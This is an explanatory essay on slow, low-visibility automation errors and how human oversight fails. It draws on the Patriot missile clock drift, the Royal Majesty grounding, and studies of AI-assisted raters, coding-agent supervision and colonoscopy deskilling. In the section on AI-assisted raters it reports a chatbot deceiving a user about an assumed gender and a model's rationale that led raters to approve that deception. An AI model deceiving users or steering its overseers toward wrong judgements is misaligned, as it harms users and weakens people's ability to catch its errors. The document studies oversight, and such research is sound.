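# Slow, low-visibility automation errors and the redesign of human oversight

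## What slow, low-visibility automation errors are

Human oversight of automation is the work of watching an automated system, noticing its errors and correcting them. An overseer is anyone responsible for this work, such as a ship's officer who watches the autopilot, a radiologist who checks software that marks suspicious regions on a scan, or an auditor who reviews a year of automated decisions. Some errors are easy to notice because the machine stops, an alarm sounds or the output is absurd. A slow error grows gradually, or has consequences that appear long after it occurs. A low-visibility error produces no alarm, outage or obviously wrong output. An error can have either quality alone. When it has both, everyone involved may keep trusting the system while the damage builds up.

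### When oversight happens

Overseers can step in before, during or after an automated action. When they review an action beforehand, it takes effect only once a person approves it. AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a chain of steps with little human direction, often ask their users for such approval as they run. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, treat this as one form of keeping a "human in the loop", which covers any arrangement where people take part in a system's operation by validating output, giving feedback or making decisions. Under live monitoring, the system acts without waiting for approval, while the overseer watches and can stop it, correct it or take over. Auditors review decisions too late to prevent them, but can compare many side by side and change how the system handles later ones.

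In each arrangement the overseer has to monitor and intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition of human oversight on these two tasks, and adds that to intervene, the overseer must understand when action is needed and have enough control to carry it out. It also separates oversight of single outputs, such as a radiologist correcting the report on one patient, from what it calls systemic oversight, such as a designer watching performance across many cases and retraining the software when it falls. The distinction matters a good deal for slow errors, because a radiologist looking at one scan can't see that a system that used to miss two tumours in a hundred now misses four, while a table of the year's results may show the change clearly.

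### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described the basic difficulty with relying on humans to back up automation in "Ironies of Automation", a short paper about industrial plants and flight decks. A designer who wants to eliminate the operator automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator with the rest, which Bainbridge called "an arbitrary collection of tasks". The operator must monitor whether the automatic system is working correctly and, if it is not, call someone more experienced or take over. Taking over requires manual skill to bring the process back under control and cognitive skill to diagnose what went wrong.

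Both depend on practice, which automation has removed. Inner Airmanship's *Isn't It Ironic, Don't You Think* (2018) quotes Bainbridge's observation that physical skills deteriorate without use, "particularly the refinements of gain and timing". Gain here means the size of a correction relative to the deviation. An operator who has lost the feel for it corrects too much or too late and can set the process swinging back and forth. Years of watching a machine can therefore turn an experienced operator into an inexperienced one. People also take manual control when something is already wrong with the process, so they need to take unusual actions and arguably need more skill than ordinary running required.

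This leads to the first irony listed in *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later reconsideration of the paper: the more advanced the control system, the more crucial the human contribution. Mitchell and colleagues state the other half of the irony, that the more a system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness degrade. Measurements from colonoscopy and aviation give some evidence of how quickly those skills decline.

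Bainbridge's discussion of takeover assumes that somebody has noticed the need for it. That assumption fails for a slow, low-visibility error because no event alerts the operator, however skilled. Detection then depends on monitoring, which people do badly. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a classic experiment in which even highly motivated people struggled to keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour.

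### Complacency, automation bias and the out-of-the-loop problem

Researchers use three terms for the ways an overseer can fail while the automation is running. One is automation complacency, which means monitoring a system less because it usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found complacency where people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. The word somewhat unfairly suggests laziness, since people have limited attention and it may be sensible to give less of it to a part that has never failed, until it fails.

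Automation bias is following a system's wrong output, or missing a problem the system fails to flag, despite other available evidence. Communications of the ACM describes both errors in early autopilot accidents, where some pilots accepted the autopilot's output and others did nothing because it had not alerted them.

The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is currently going on) when someone moves from doing a task to watching a machine do it. Steering a ship by hand requires knowing where it is, but a person watching an autopilot has to make a separate effort to know.

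Complacency and automation bias overlap, and papers separate them differently. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, divide them by the kind of machine error, with incorrect advice triggering automation bias and missing advice reflecting complacency. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, count both reactions as automation bias. Parasuraman and Riley group monitoring failures and decision biases under "misuse", their word for overreliance. It seems more useful to define complacency as never looking at the evidence, and automation bias as having it in view but letting the machine's output prevail. Either could explain a missed problem that no alarm flagged, and only a record of where the overseer was looking would show which one did.

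A person can be out of the loop without being complacent or biased. They may check the automation often and trust it little, yet lack the up-to-date understanding of the situation needed to interpret a reading. Gan and Gan also distinguish being out of the loop from losing competence. An expert who has not followed the current situation needs time to catch up, whereas one whose skill has decayed will perform badly even after a full briefing.

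### Slowness and visibility as five properties

An error can be slow or hidden in one respect but not in another. Five properties describe the possibilities.

Speed of onset is how quickly the system's output departs from the correct one. Gaube and colleagues mention both extremes among the risks of AI: performance that degrades over time and complete breakdown in a power cut. Delay before harm is the interval between the error and the first damage, and it varies independently of speed of onset. Mitchell and colleagues list the silent deletion of files among agent failures. The deletion takes an instant, but it may be a year before anyone needs the files.

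Presence of a warning is whether an alarm, message or stoppage marks the error where the overseer will notice it. A warning light hardly counts if no one is there to see it. Concentration of harm is how far the damage falls on a few people at one time and place rather than spreading in small amounts over many. An overcharge of two dollars on each of a million bills costs customers two million dollars in total, but no customer loses enough to investigate. Ease of tracing is how readily someone who sees the harm can connect it to the automation. When a patient deteriorates after a scan, people could blame the illness itself, a late appointment or a tired doctor, as well as the software that failed to mark the bleeding.

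An error is slow if it has either a gradual onset or a long delay. Its visibility to the overseer depends most on the warning. If the overseer misses the error, how concentrated the harm is and how easy it is to trace largely determine whether anyone else traces it back to the error.

"Silent failure", "model drift" and "latent design fault" are related to "slow error" but mean different things. A silent failure is one that occurs without a warning, and it can be fast, as when a sensor fails in a millisecond. Model drift is a change in an AI model's effectiveness over time, commonly because the cases it handles have come to differ from those in its training data. It is one cause of slow errors, though careful tracking can make it quite visible. A latent design fault is a defect that is present in a system from the start but has no effect until particular conditions trigger it. It may then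 cause a sudden crash or a gradual error. The failure of a Patriot missile battery in 1991 came from a latent fault that caused a slow error to begin again each time the crew switched the system on.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. Alpha Battery, the Patriot air-defence unit protecting the nearby air base, did not fire at the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, the audit agency of Congress, attributes the failure to the way the system's computer handled time.

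After the radar first detected an object with the characteristics of a Scud, the computer used the object's velocity and the time of the last detection to predict where it should appear next. The computer then processed only the radar returns from that area, called the range gate, and confirmed the object as a Scud if it appeared there. The system's clock counted the time since start-up as a whole number of tenths of a second, which the computer had to convert into seconds, in effect by multiplying it by 0.1.

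The number 0.1 has no exact binary form. Its binary expansion repeats for ever, as one third does in decimals:

0.1 = 0.0001100110011001100110011001100… (binary)

The computer's registers held only 24 bits. If one bit holds the sign, 23 remain for the fraction, and the computer stores 0.00011001100110011001100. As an ordinary fraction that is 838,860 divided by 8,388,608 (2 to the power 23), where the true numerator would be 838,860.8. The missing piece, 0.8 divided by 8,388,608, is about 0.0000000954. Each tick of the clock therefore lost about a ten-millionth of a second. A hundred hours contain 3,600,000 ticks, so:

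3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

The same arithmetic reproduces every other entry in GAO's table of errors, from 0.0034 seconds after one hour to 0.2472 after 72.

After 100 hours, the timing error was about a third of a second, which GAO says shifted the range gate by about 687 metres. That figure implies a Scud moving at some 2,000 metres a second. At the 3,750 miles an hour that GAO gives elsewhere for the Scud, the shift would be nearer 575 metres. The difference hardly matters, since the system lost its target once the gate had shifted by about 137 metres, which took around 20 hours.

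On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours of continuous running. Officials confirmed the loss of accuracy, corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they sent users a message that "very long run times" could shift the gate and that a software change was on its way, but they did not specify how many hours counted as very long. Alpha Battery had been running for over 100 hours when the Scud arrived on 25 February, and the corrected software reached Dhahran the next day. *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (The Seattle Times, 1991) cites Army documents that date the arrival of the tape carrying the new software in Saudi Arabia to 24 February. Both dates can be correct if the tape then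 took two days to reach the base.

Besides the tape, another remedy was to switch the system off and on again, which reset the clock to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds. The Project Office could also have calculated how often to do this. Its officials told GAO that the system would fail to track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 percent, and at a drift of 20 percent every eight hours, that would take 20 hours. Nobody did this calculation before the attack. Officials assumed that no user would run a battery for so long. That had been reasonable for a weapon designed to move every few hours in Europe, but it was wrong for one guarding a fixed base against missiles.

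In terms of the five properties, the onset was gradual, the battery's crew had no warning they could use, and the harm was instantaneous and concentrated. The failure could be traced, and the Army announced the results of its own investigation in mid-June. Finding the drift before it did harm depended on measurement. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders declined to attach portable ones for fear of an unexpected shutdown. Israeli commanders did attach them, and their recordings gave the Project Office in Huntsville its figures on the drift, which the crew at Dhahran still could not see two weeks later.

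### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the passenger ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. At 22:25 the following evening it ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, traces the position error to a problem with an antenna cable.

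A GPS receiver sent the ship's position to an autopilot, which steered along a programmed track and corrected for wind and current. At 12:52, less than an hour after departure, the cable connection to the GPS antenna separated enough to interrupt the signal. The signal returned briefly, then disappeared for good at about 13:11. The receiver then switched, as designed, to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the last known point, the compass heading and the measured speed, but does not properly account for sideways drift. An east-northeasterly wind and sea pushed the ship off its track by roughly half a mile an hour, and the autopilot, with no true position for comparison, did not correct the drift.

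The receiver gave a warning, a series of chirps lasting one second in all, and its small screen showed SOL and DR, meaning that the satellite solution was unavailable and dead reckoning was in use. But the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, and the position display at the console did not change. The installer had not connected the receiver's switch for an external alarm. The receiver also marked its outgoing data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark, because its engineers expected a receiver without satellite data to signal the problem in other ways.

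The crew relied on an autopilot alarm to warn them of bad position data. The autopilot kept its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded a loud alarm if the GPS receiver's position differed from it by more than 200 metres. The alarm had usually gone off during earlier GPS dropouts. On this voyage, the receiver was also producing a dead-reckoning estimate from the same compass and speed log, so the autopilot was comparing two nearly identical calculations. They agreed all the way to the shoal, so the alarm did not sound. The officers also plotted hourly fixes by hand on a paper chart, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the plots were not the independent check they appeared to be.

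The crew had other evidence available. The ship carried a working receiver for Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system with land-based transmitters. The chief officer testified that he compared it with the GPS at 17:00 and 18:00 and found the two about a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile with the distance the ship had drifted by then. The NTSB concluded that no one had deliberately cross-checked them. A logger on the rear wall of the bridge had been printing a constant speed of 12.7 knots and the same two impossible courses since the previous afternoon. If someone had changed the depth alarm from its harbour setting of zero, it would have sounded perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding.

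In the early evening the chief officer saw a buoy on radar at the time and bearing he expected for the one marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the right one. The officer who took over the watch never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, then blue and white water ahead. The officer acknowledged the reports but took no action.

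The NTSB writes that the error went undetected for "more than 34 hours." That figure fits the whole voyage, counted from when the ship left the pier at 12:03. The ship grounded about 33 and a half hours after the signal was first interrupted.

The case shows all three failures of attention and judgement. Each officer knew what SOL and DR meant but testified that he had not seen them, which suggests complacency towards a navigation system that had been highly reliable for three and a half years. The missing buoy and the unexplained lights were in plain view, but the officers trusted the map on the screen, as automation bias would predict. When the ship suddenly veered at 22:20, the second officer took the wheel without knowing where he was; NTSB investigators described watch officers in this position as "out of the control loop". In their finding of probable cause, the investigators also cited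 the shipping company's training and the design of the bridge system, which they described as having a "silent" failure mode.

The equipment did fail silently, but the silent failure and the slow error were separate. After the momentary loss of satellite data, the error in the ship's position took a day and a half to grow from zero to a dangerous size. The error was traced quickly once it had caused harm. Immediately after the grounding, the master had the two receivers checked and learned that the GPS position was wrong by at least 15 miles.

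### Two hard cases

Software teams commonly run a scanner, which searches new code for security flaws, alongside the compiler, which turns the code into something a computer can run. The two are independent, and Gan and Gan point out that code can compile even when a scanner has failed to analyse it. If a scanner stops analysing one part of a product, the product still builds and customers still receive updates. The list of findings for that part is empty, as it would be if the code were clean.

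The error begins suddenly, so it is slow only if the harm is delayed, as it usually will be. A flaw that gets through on Wednesday may go unexploited for months, while the amount of unexamined code grows with every change. But an attacker might find the flaw on Thursday, in which case the error was never slow. This is a weakness in the definition, because nobody can measure the delay until the harm occurs. At the time of the fault, one can only estimate it.

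Visibility depends on how the failure is reported. If a failed analysis blocks the release, or sends the reviewers a message they will read, it is an ordinary outage, and the team knows that it must check the code by other means. A failure that appears only in a log is a low-visibility error. The technical fault is identical in both cases, so classifying errors by fault alone would miss the difference. Gan and Gan likewise distinguish an interruption that the organisation recognises from a silent failure of the checker.

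A slow error can be visible to one overseer and hidden from another. For example, the accuracy of an automated system for deciding benefit claims might fall by a third of a percentage point a month, with the figure published monthly in a public table. A caseworker who reviews claims one at a time gets no alarm and sees no obviously wrong output, so for that caseworker the decline has low visibility even though the table is public. The decline is visible to a manager who receives the table and has the authority to act on it, so if it continues for two years, the problem is an inadequate response.

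Publishing a number helps little unless it reaches someone who can interpret it and intervene. On 21 February 1991, the Army told Patriot users in a message that very long running times would shift the range gate. It didn't specify a number of hours, so the crew of Alpha Battery could not tell from the message that their own system had already been running too long.

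## Why people overlook the errors of a mostly reliable system

An overseer can miss an error while still having the skill to recognise it. The officers of the Royal Majesty could all have understood the warning on their GPS receiver, but none noticed it. Attention can slip within the first half hour of watching a machine, long before skill fades from disuse. Even an attentive overseer may look in the wrong place, or see the right evidence and still trust the machine instead.

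### Watching automation that seldom fails

In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they described as the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Their participants had to detect the failures of an automated system while doing other work. The system's reliability was constant in one condition and varied in the other. After about 20 minutes, people detected substantially fewer failures when reliability was constant. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, regardless of whether reliability varied.

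The single-task result shows that people could see the failures. When reliability was constant, they seem to have attended to the other tasks instead, perhaps because they had no reason to keep checking a machine that always performed equally well. Most commercial automation resembles the constant condition by design. A slow error makes the problem worse because the overseer can go on believing the system is reliable after its reliability has declined.

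Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review confirmed the effect, again for people with competing tasks. It found complacency in both experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it. The claim is therefore limited to people who have other tasks to do. Someone whose only job is to watch the system may do it well, though probably not for long when there is rarely anything to see.

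### When errors are rare

People are more likely to miss something because it is rare, even when they aren't relying on an automated system. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects, a rough imitation of a baggage X-ray. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30 percent when only one display in a hundred did. They also took much less time to decide that a display contained no tool when tools were rare.

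Later experiments trace the effect to people giving up the search sooner and demanding stronger evidence before they report a target. A reviewer can therefore stop before seeing an error, or see it and let it pass because the evidence seems too weak.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, proposed a less worrying explanation. They found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that many had seen the target but pressed the wrong key out of habit. When they were allowed to correct their last response, they caught their mistakes. On this evidence, low prevalence may not be a general cause of high miss rates. But this correction depends on the searcher soon realising that the answer was wrong, so it would not help an overseer who never saw the error.

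*The ultra-rare-item effect*, a study by Mitroff and Biggs, used millions of searches to show that people are especially likely to miss very rare targets. The searches came from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Detection depended on how often each particular item appeared, as well as how often targets appeared in general. A reviewer who catches familiar mistakes every day may therefore be poorly prepared to catch an unfamiliar one.

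Breast screening has similar base rates. Mitroff and Biggs put the cancer rate in mammography at about 0.5 percent, and one sign of cancer, architectural distortion, at less than 0.05 percent of cases. *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, in Scientific American, suggests that low prevalence may account for about half of the cancers that screening misses. The estimate comes from cases chosen for a study and doesn't measure any hospital's performance.

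A person reviewing a machine's output is searching for its errors, which become rarer as the machine improves. Fewer errors can then get through in total, even if the reviewer misses a larger share of them. In 1,000 of the displays Wolfe and colleagues used, people would miss about 35 targets if there were 500 to find, but only 3 if there were 10. If those targets were machine errors, the rare ones would do less damage in total, although each would be more than four times as likely to get past the reviewer.

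### When advice displaces a correct judgement

The search experiments give people no advice, whereas Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested what happens when an AI model suggests the answer. They assembled 3,957 questions related to the oversight of AI from eight datasets. Some asked whether a chatbot's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, while others tested factual or cultural knowledge. The researchers recruited 416 raters through Prolific, which supplies paid participants for online studies, and collected three judgements per question in each of three conditions, 35,613 in total. The three raters for each question in each condition formed a committee, and their most common answer counted as the committee's answer.

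In the unassisted condition, raters worked without AI advice. Under "Top-N" assistance, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale. The interface showed the candidates in random order and hid the model's confidence to encourage raters to weigh the alternatives. The other method, iterative subtask delegation, used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to split each question into smaller ones and answer those it was confident about, leaving the rest to the rater.

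Top-N assistance barely changed overall committee accuracy, which went from 62.5 to 61.7 percent, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points on questions that Sonnet got right when answering alone, but fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent on those it got wrong.

Overall accuracy is an average of these two groups, weighted by their sizes. Sonnet was right on 65.3 percent of the questions and wrong on 34.7 percent. The committees' accuracy where it was right follows from the other figures, at about 76.2 percent unassisted and 83.5 percent with assistance:

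Unassisted: 0.653 × 76.2 + 0.347 × 36.7 = 49.8 + 12.7 = 62.5

Top-N: 0.653 × 83.5 + 0.347 × 20.6 = 54.5 + 7.1 ≈ 61.7

Assistance added about 4.8 points to overall accuracy through the questions Sonnet got right and removed about 5.6 through those it got wrong. Overall accuracy therefore fell by less than one point, even though the committees stopped making more than two fifths of their earlier corrections. An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would have no reason to suspect a change.

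Delegation raised overall accuracy from 62.5 to 64.5 percent. Accuracy rose by 11.5 points on questions that Gemini got right, but fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent on those it got wrong. Gemini alone was right on about 63.4 percent of questions, so the gain added about 7.3 points to overall accuracy and the loss subtracted about 5.3. Judged by overall accuracy alone, delegation looks like a success, even though the committees corrected far fewer of Gemini's errors.

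Individual raters showed the same pattern. With the eight datasets weighted equally, their accuracy on questions the model got wrong fell by 12.6 points with Top-N and 10.8 points with delegation, and both confidence intervals are far from zero.

Offering alternatives did little to help. When Sonnet's favourite answer to a deception question was wrong but a correct candidate was also listed, only 11 percent of the raters who picked a listed candidate picked the correct one, even though the interface did not show which one Sonnet preferred. In one of these conversations, a chatbot tells a user that they are "statistically less likely" to have an eating disorder, which presumes the user is male. When asked directly, it then claims to have no information about the user's gender. All three unassisted raters recognised the deception. Two of the three assisted raters chose the opposite answer,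 which Sonnet had justified by saying that the chatbot truthfully said it didn't know.

Delegation often left the rater with little to do. On CulturalBench, a dataset of cultural questions, the model answered 96 percent of the subtasks, and in 86.5 percent of sessions it left none blank, so the rater was reviewing a completed form. Breaking a question into steps could also mislead raters when the model knew the answer. One question asked for a Danish film director born a set number of years after two other people. Gemini answered correctly on its own, but three raters who started from different pre-filled facts each named a different wrong director.

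Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons, which do not establish that assistance caused the changes. They ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. On the household-robot questions, 11 people supplied all the unassisted judgements, compared with 43 under delegation, so a few unusually careful raters could have raised the baseline. The researchers also compared raters with the model's standalone answer, which was not always the advice they saw. On the factual and cultural questions, the standalone models could search the web but the assistants could not, which may explain much of the 26-point fall in accuracy under Top-N on FACTS, the factual dataset.

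Errors in handling the data nearly reversed one result. Older ratings were mistakenly included in the unassisted group on FACTS, giving it about seven votes per question, while the assisted groups had about three. Combining more votes improves accuracy, so the unassisted group looked better than it was until the researchers removed the extra votes. They have not released the human ratings, which limits independent checking.

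The models in this study were also far from "mostly reliable", because the researchers chose questions that models often got wrong. The rare-target effect can therefore hardly explain the losses. Automation bias fits the pattern better, since the raters had the evidence in front of them. If a model erred only once in a hundred questions, rarity might cause more misses, but the researchers didn't test that.

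### Checking without finding

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded the intermediate steps of people supervising an AI agent that wrote and edited code for them. Such steps can show how an overseer went wrong, which a record of right and wrong answers doesn't. Each of 36 participants completed six short Python tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and one with a silent defect that the tests didn't catch. Participants were told that the tests covered only basic functions.

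One task was to total a gym member's charges. The silent defect made the code ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not expose this, nor would a sensible test of cancelled charges. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the total should then be zero. The participant would still have to notice that the total was wrong, work out why and fix the code.

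For 71 attempts at tasks with silent defects, the researchers traced how far the participant got:

| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 attempts) | Round 2 (35 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required tests | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Resolved it by this route | 9 | 17 |
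| Resolved it by any route | 10 | 18 |

Across both rounds, people did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 attempts and resolved the defect in 28. They most often failed because they did not check anything relevant to the defect. In 23 attempts they did only generic checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to "check" its own code. In five more they investigated a plausible but unrelated risk. In another five they produced output that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant. An activity log would record all three kinds of attempt as review.

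Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 attempts where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes when they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Self-described beginners resolved about 17 percent of silent defects. Advanced programmers did better but still resolved only 57 percent, and that group had just seven people.

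Resolution rose from 27.8 percent in the first round to 51.4 percent in the second, although people were no more likely to make extra checks. When they had evidence of the defect, they recognised it in 11 of 15 attempts in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. After the researchers allowed for differences between tasks, the improvements in recognition and resolution were statistically significant, but the increases in relevant checking and in revealing evidence were not. The change in how people interpreted what they found is therefore better supported than any change in how they looked for it.

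Between the rounds, participants saw the results of their first three solutions. One said afterwards that learning of an unexpected failure made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. Feedback is a plausible cause of the improvement, but every participant had received both feedback and more practice by then, so the study can't separate their effects. Average confidence fell only slightly, from 4.17 before the feedback to 4.09 after it.

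The effect of a visible failure seems to have faded quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct solution came in between. This resembles the 1993 finding that varying reliability keeps people watching, but the 11 attempts came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. The tasks also varied widely in difficulty. Participants caught the refund defect in 9 of 12 attempts, but caught a defect that wrongly merged back-to-back gym classes in only 1 of 12. Figures such as "39 percent resolved" therefore apply to these particular defects and are weak evidence of how often programmers miss errors in general.

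### Whether fewer total errors are enough

A defender of AI assistance could accept all of this and still argue that correcting fewer of the machine's mistakes may not matter much if people make fewer mistakes in total with the machine than without it.

There is good evidence that AI assistance can cut total error substantially. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analysed ChatBench, an experiment in which workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, then saw an AI's response and could revise their answer. Accuracy rose from 61.2 to 82.4 percent. Workers relied on the AI too little, giving its evidence only about a quarter of the weight an ideal reasoner would have.

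Kong and colleagues also built a model of when assistance helps. It represents a worker's evidence and the AI's as scores, positive for one answer and negative for the other, and the worker goes by the sign of a weighted sum. In the simplest case the worker treats the AI's evidence as entirely new:

combined score = own score + β × AI's score

β is the worker's trust in the AI, with 1 meaning no discount, and λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the worker already has and therefore counts twice. Assistance can make the worker less accurate only if λ is greater than 1 − β/2 and the AI is also weak compared with the worker. At full trust, the overlap has to exceed 50 percent. At the trust level measured in ChatBench, 0.285, it has to exceed about 86 percent. The estimated overlaps were 7 percent for one AI model and 13 percent for the other, so on this account the workers were far from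 the conditions in which advice reduces accuracy. They had also committed to their own answers before seeing the AI's, a safeguard that the raters in Shi and colleagues' study did not have.

The reply is therefore right about some settings, and it gets stronger as the model improves. Suppose Top-N assistance always added 7.3 percentage points to accuracy where the model was right and subtracted 16.1 points where it was wrong. Assistance would raise overall accuracy whenever the model was right on more than about 69 percent of questions. If the model was right on 95 percent, assistance would add about six points, but the committee's chance of correcting a model error would still have fallen from 37 to 21 percent. These effects would probably not stay constant in practice, but a rise in overall accuracy would still become weaker evidence that people are catching the model's errors as the model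 improves.

Judging by total accuracy alone would also favor removing the people in some cases. In ChatBench, GPT-4o scored 88.4 percent alone, while workers who had its help scored 85.1 percent. Sonnet alone, at 65.3 percent, also beat the committees it assisted. But people are usually kept to catch the machine's errors, so the relevant measure is their accuracy on those errors.

With assistance, committees were less accurate on detailed household-robot plans that were unsafe and more accurate on safe ones. Unassisted committees judged the unsafe plans correctly 89.7 percent of the time, compared with 81.2 percent with Top-N and 84.9 percent with delegation. The total counts approving a dangerous plan and refusing a harmless one as one error each, but few robot owners would consider them equally bad.

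Suppose the model gradually gets worse, and committees treat its new errors as they treated the old ones. A committee using Top-N is 83.5 percent accurate when the model is right and 20.6 percent accurate when it is wrong, so its accuracy would fall by about 0.63 points for each additional percentage point of questions the model gets wrong. An unassisted committee never sees the model's answers, so its accuracy would not change. It would also begin to disagree with the model more often, and a supervisor could count the disagreements.

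## How overseers lose skill without anyone noticing

The raters and programmers in these experiments worked with an AI for minutes or hours, which is hardly long enough to lose a skill. Many overseers work with the same machine for years and may lose the ability to recognise its errors, or never acquire it if they trained with the machine from the start.

### Deskilling, never-skilling and reduced effort

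Suppose a doctor who normally works with AI misses several growths on a day when the AI is off. The misses could have different causes, and the day's results would look the same for each. The doctor may have lost the ability to spot such growths (deskilling) or, having trained after the AI arrived, may never have learned to spot them (never-skilling). Or the doctor may still have the skill but look less carefully after months of having a machine point things out.

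Showing that someone has lost skill requires a record of how well they previously did without the automation on cases of similar difficulty. People who never had the skill have no such record, so a researcher would have to compare them with people of equal experience who trained without the automation. Reduced effort is easier to test for, at least in principle. Telling people that the next cases are an exam, or paying them for accuracy, can restore their effort within the hour, whereas a forgotten skill needs practice. Records of how people work also help distinguish lost skill from reduced effort. A doctor who examines the bowel as slowly and thoroughly as before but fails to recognise what is there has probably lost skill, while one who has begun to hurry may still have it.

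Records that would show overseers losing skill are rare. Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026), in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, point out that nobody can assess deskilling without measuring it. The UK's screening programme for diabetic eye disease regularly tests the people who grade its images, but most doctors sit no comparable test after passing their specialty exams. For younger doctors, Ong and colleagues consider never-skilling, or failing to acquire a skill in the first place, a more fundamental concern than deskilling.

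Overall accuracy barely changed with the lost corrections in Shi and colleagues' study, and it can also barely change as an overseer gradually loses skill. Suppose software gets 10 reports in 10,000 wrong and an overseer catches eight, so two bad reports get out. If the overseer's skill declines until they catch only four, six get out, but 9,994 reports in 10,000 are still correct. The overseer is unlikely to notice the decline, since people seldom discover that they have forgotten how to do something until they try to do it.

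People can know that they risk losing skills and still not notice when it happens to them. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey of US health workers in which 77 percent of physicians and 70 percent of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. They can't tell from that worry which skills they have lost or how much those skills have declined.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

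The most direct measurement so far comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) tracked this rate at four Polish centres between September 2021 and March 2022. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious areas on the live video. They then did some colonoscopies with the AI and some without it, so the researchers could compare unassisted colonoscopies before and after its introduction.

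The 19 doctors in the study had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Working without AI, they found an adenoma in 28.4 percent of procedures (226 of 795) in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent (145 of 648) in the three months after. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*, a Czech news article, notes that the later rate is below the European endoscopy society's 25 percent minimum.

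The patients in the two periods might have differed. Older people and men have more adenomas: according to HMP Global Learning Network, patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma, and men had 1.78 times the odds of women. The researchers' adjusted analysis, which took both into account, gave an odds ratio of 0.69 for exposure to AI, with a confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.89. The odds of finding an adenoma were therefore about 31 percent lower after the AI arrived. The unadjusted ratio follows from the counts:

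(145 ÷ 503) ÷ (226 ÷ 569) = 0.288 ÷ 0.397 ≈ 0.73

Adjustment did not shrink the gap, so a shift towards younger or female patients does not explain it, though some other change in the patients still could.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling. Its main objection to this one is the design, which compared two three-month periods in one country without randomising doctors to AI exposure. A general trend, a change in the mix of cases or the season might therefore have produced the difference. The first period fell largely in autumn and the second largely in winter.

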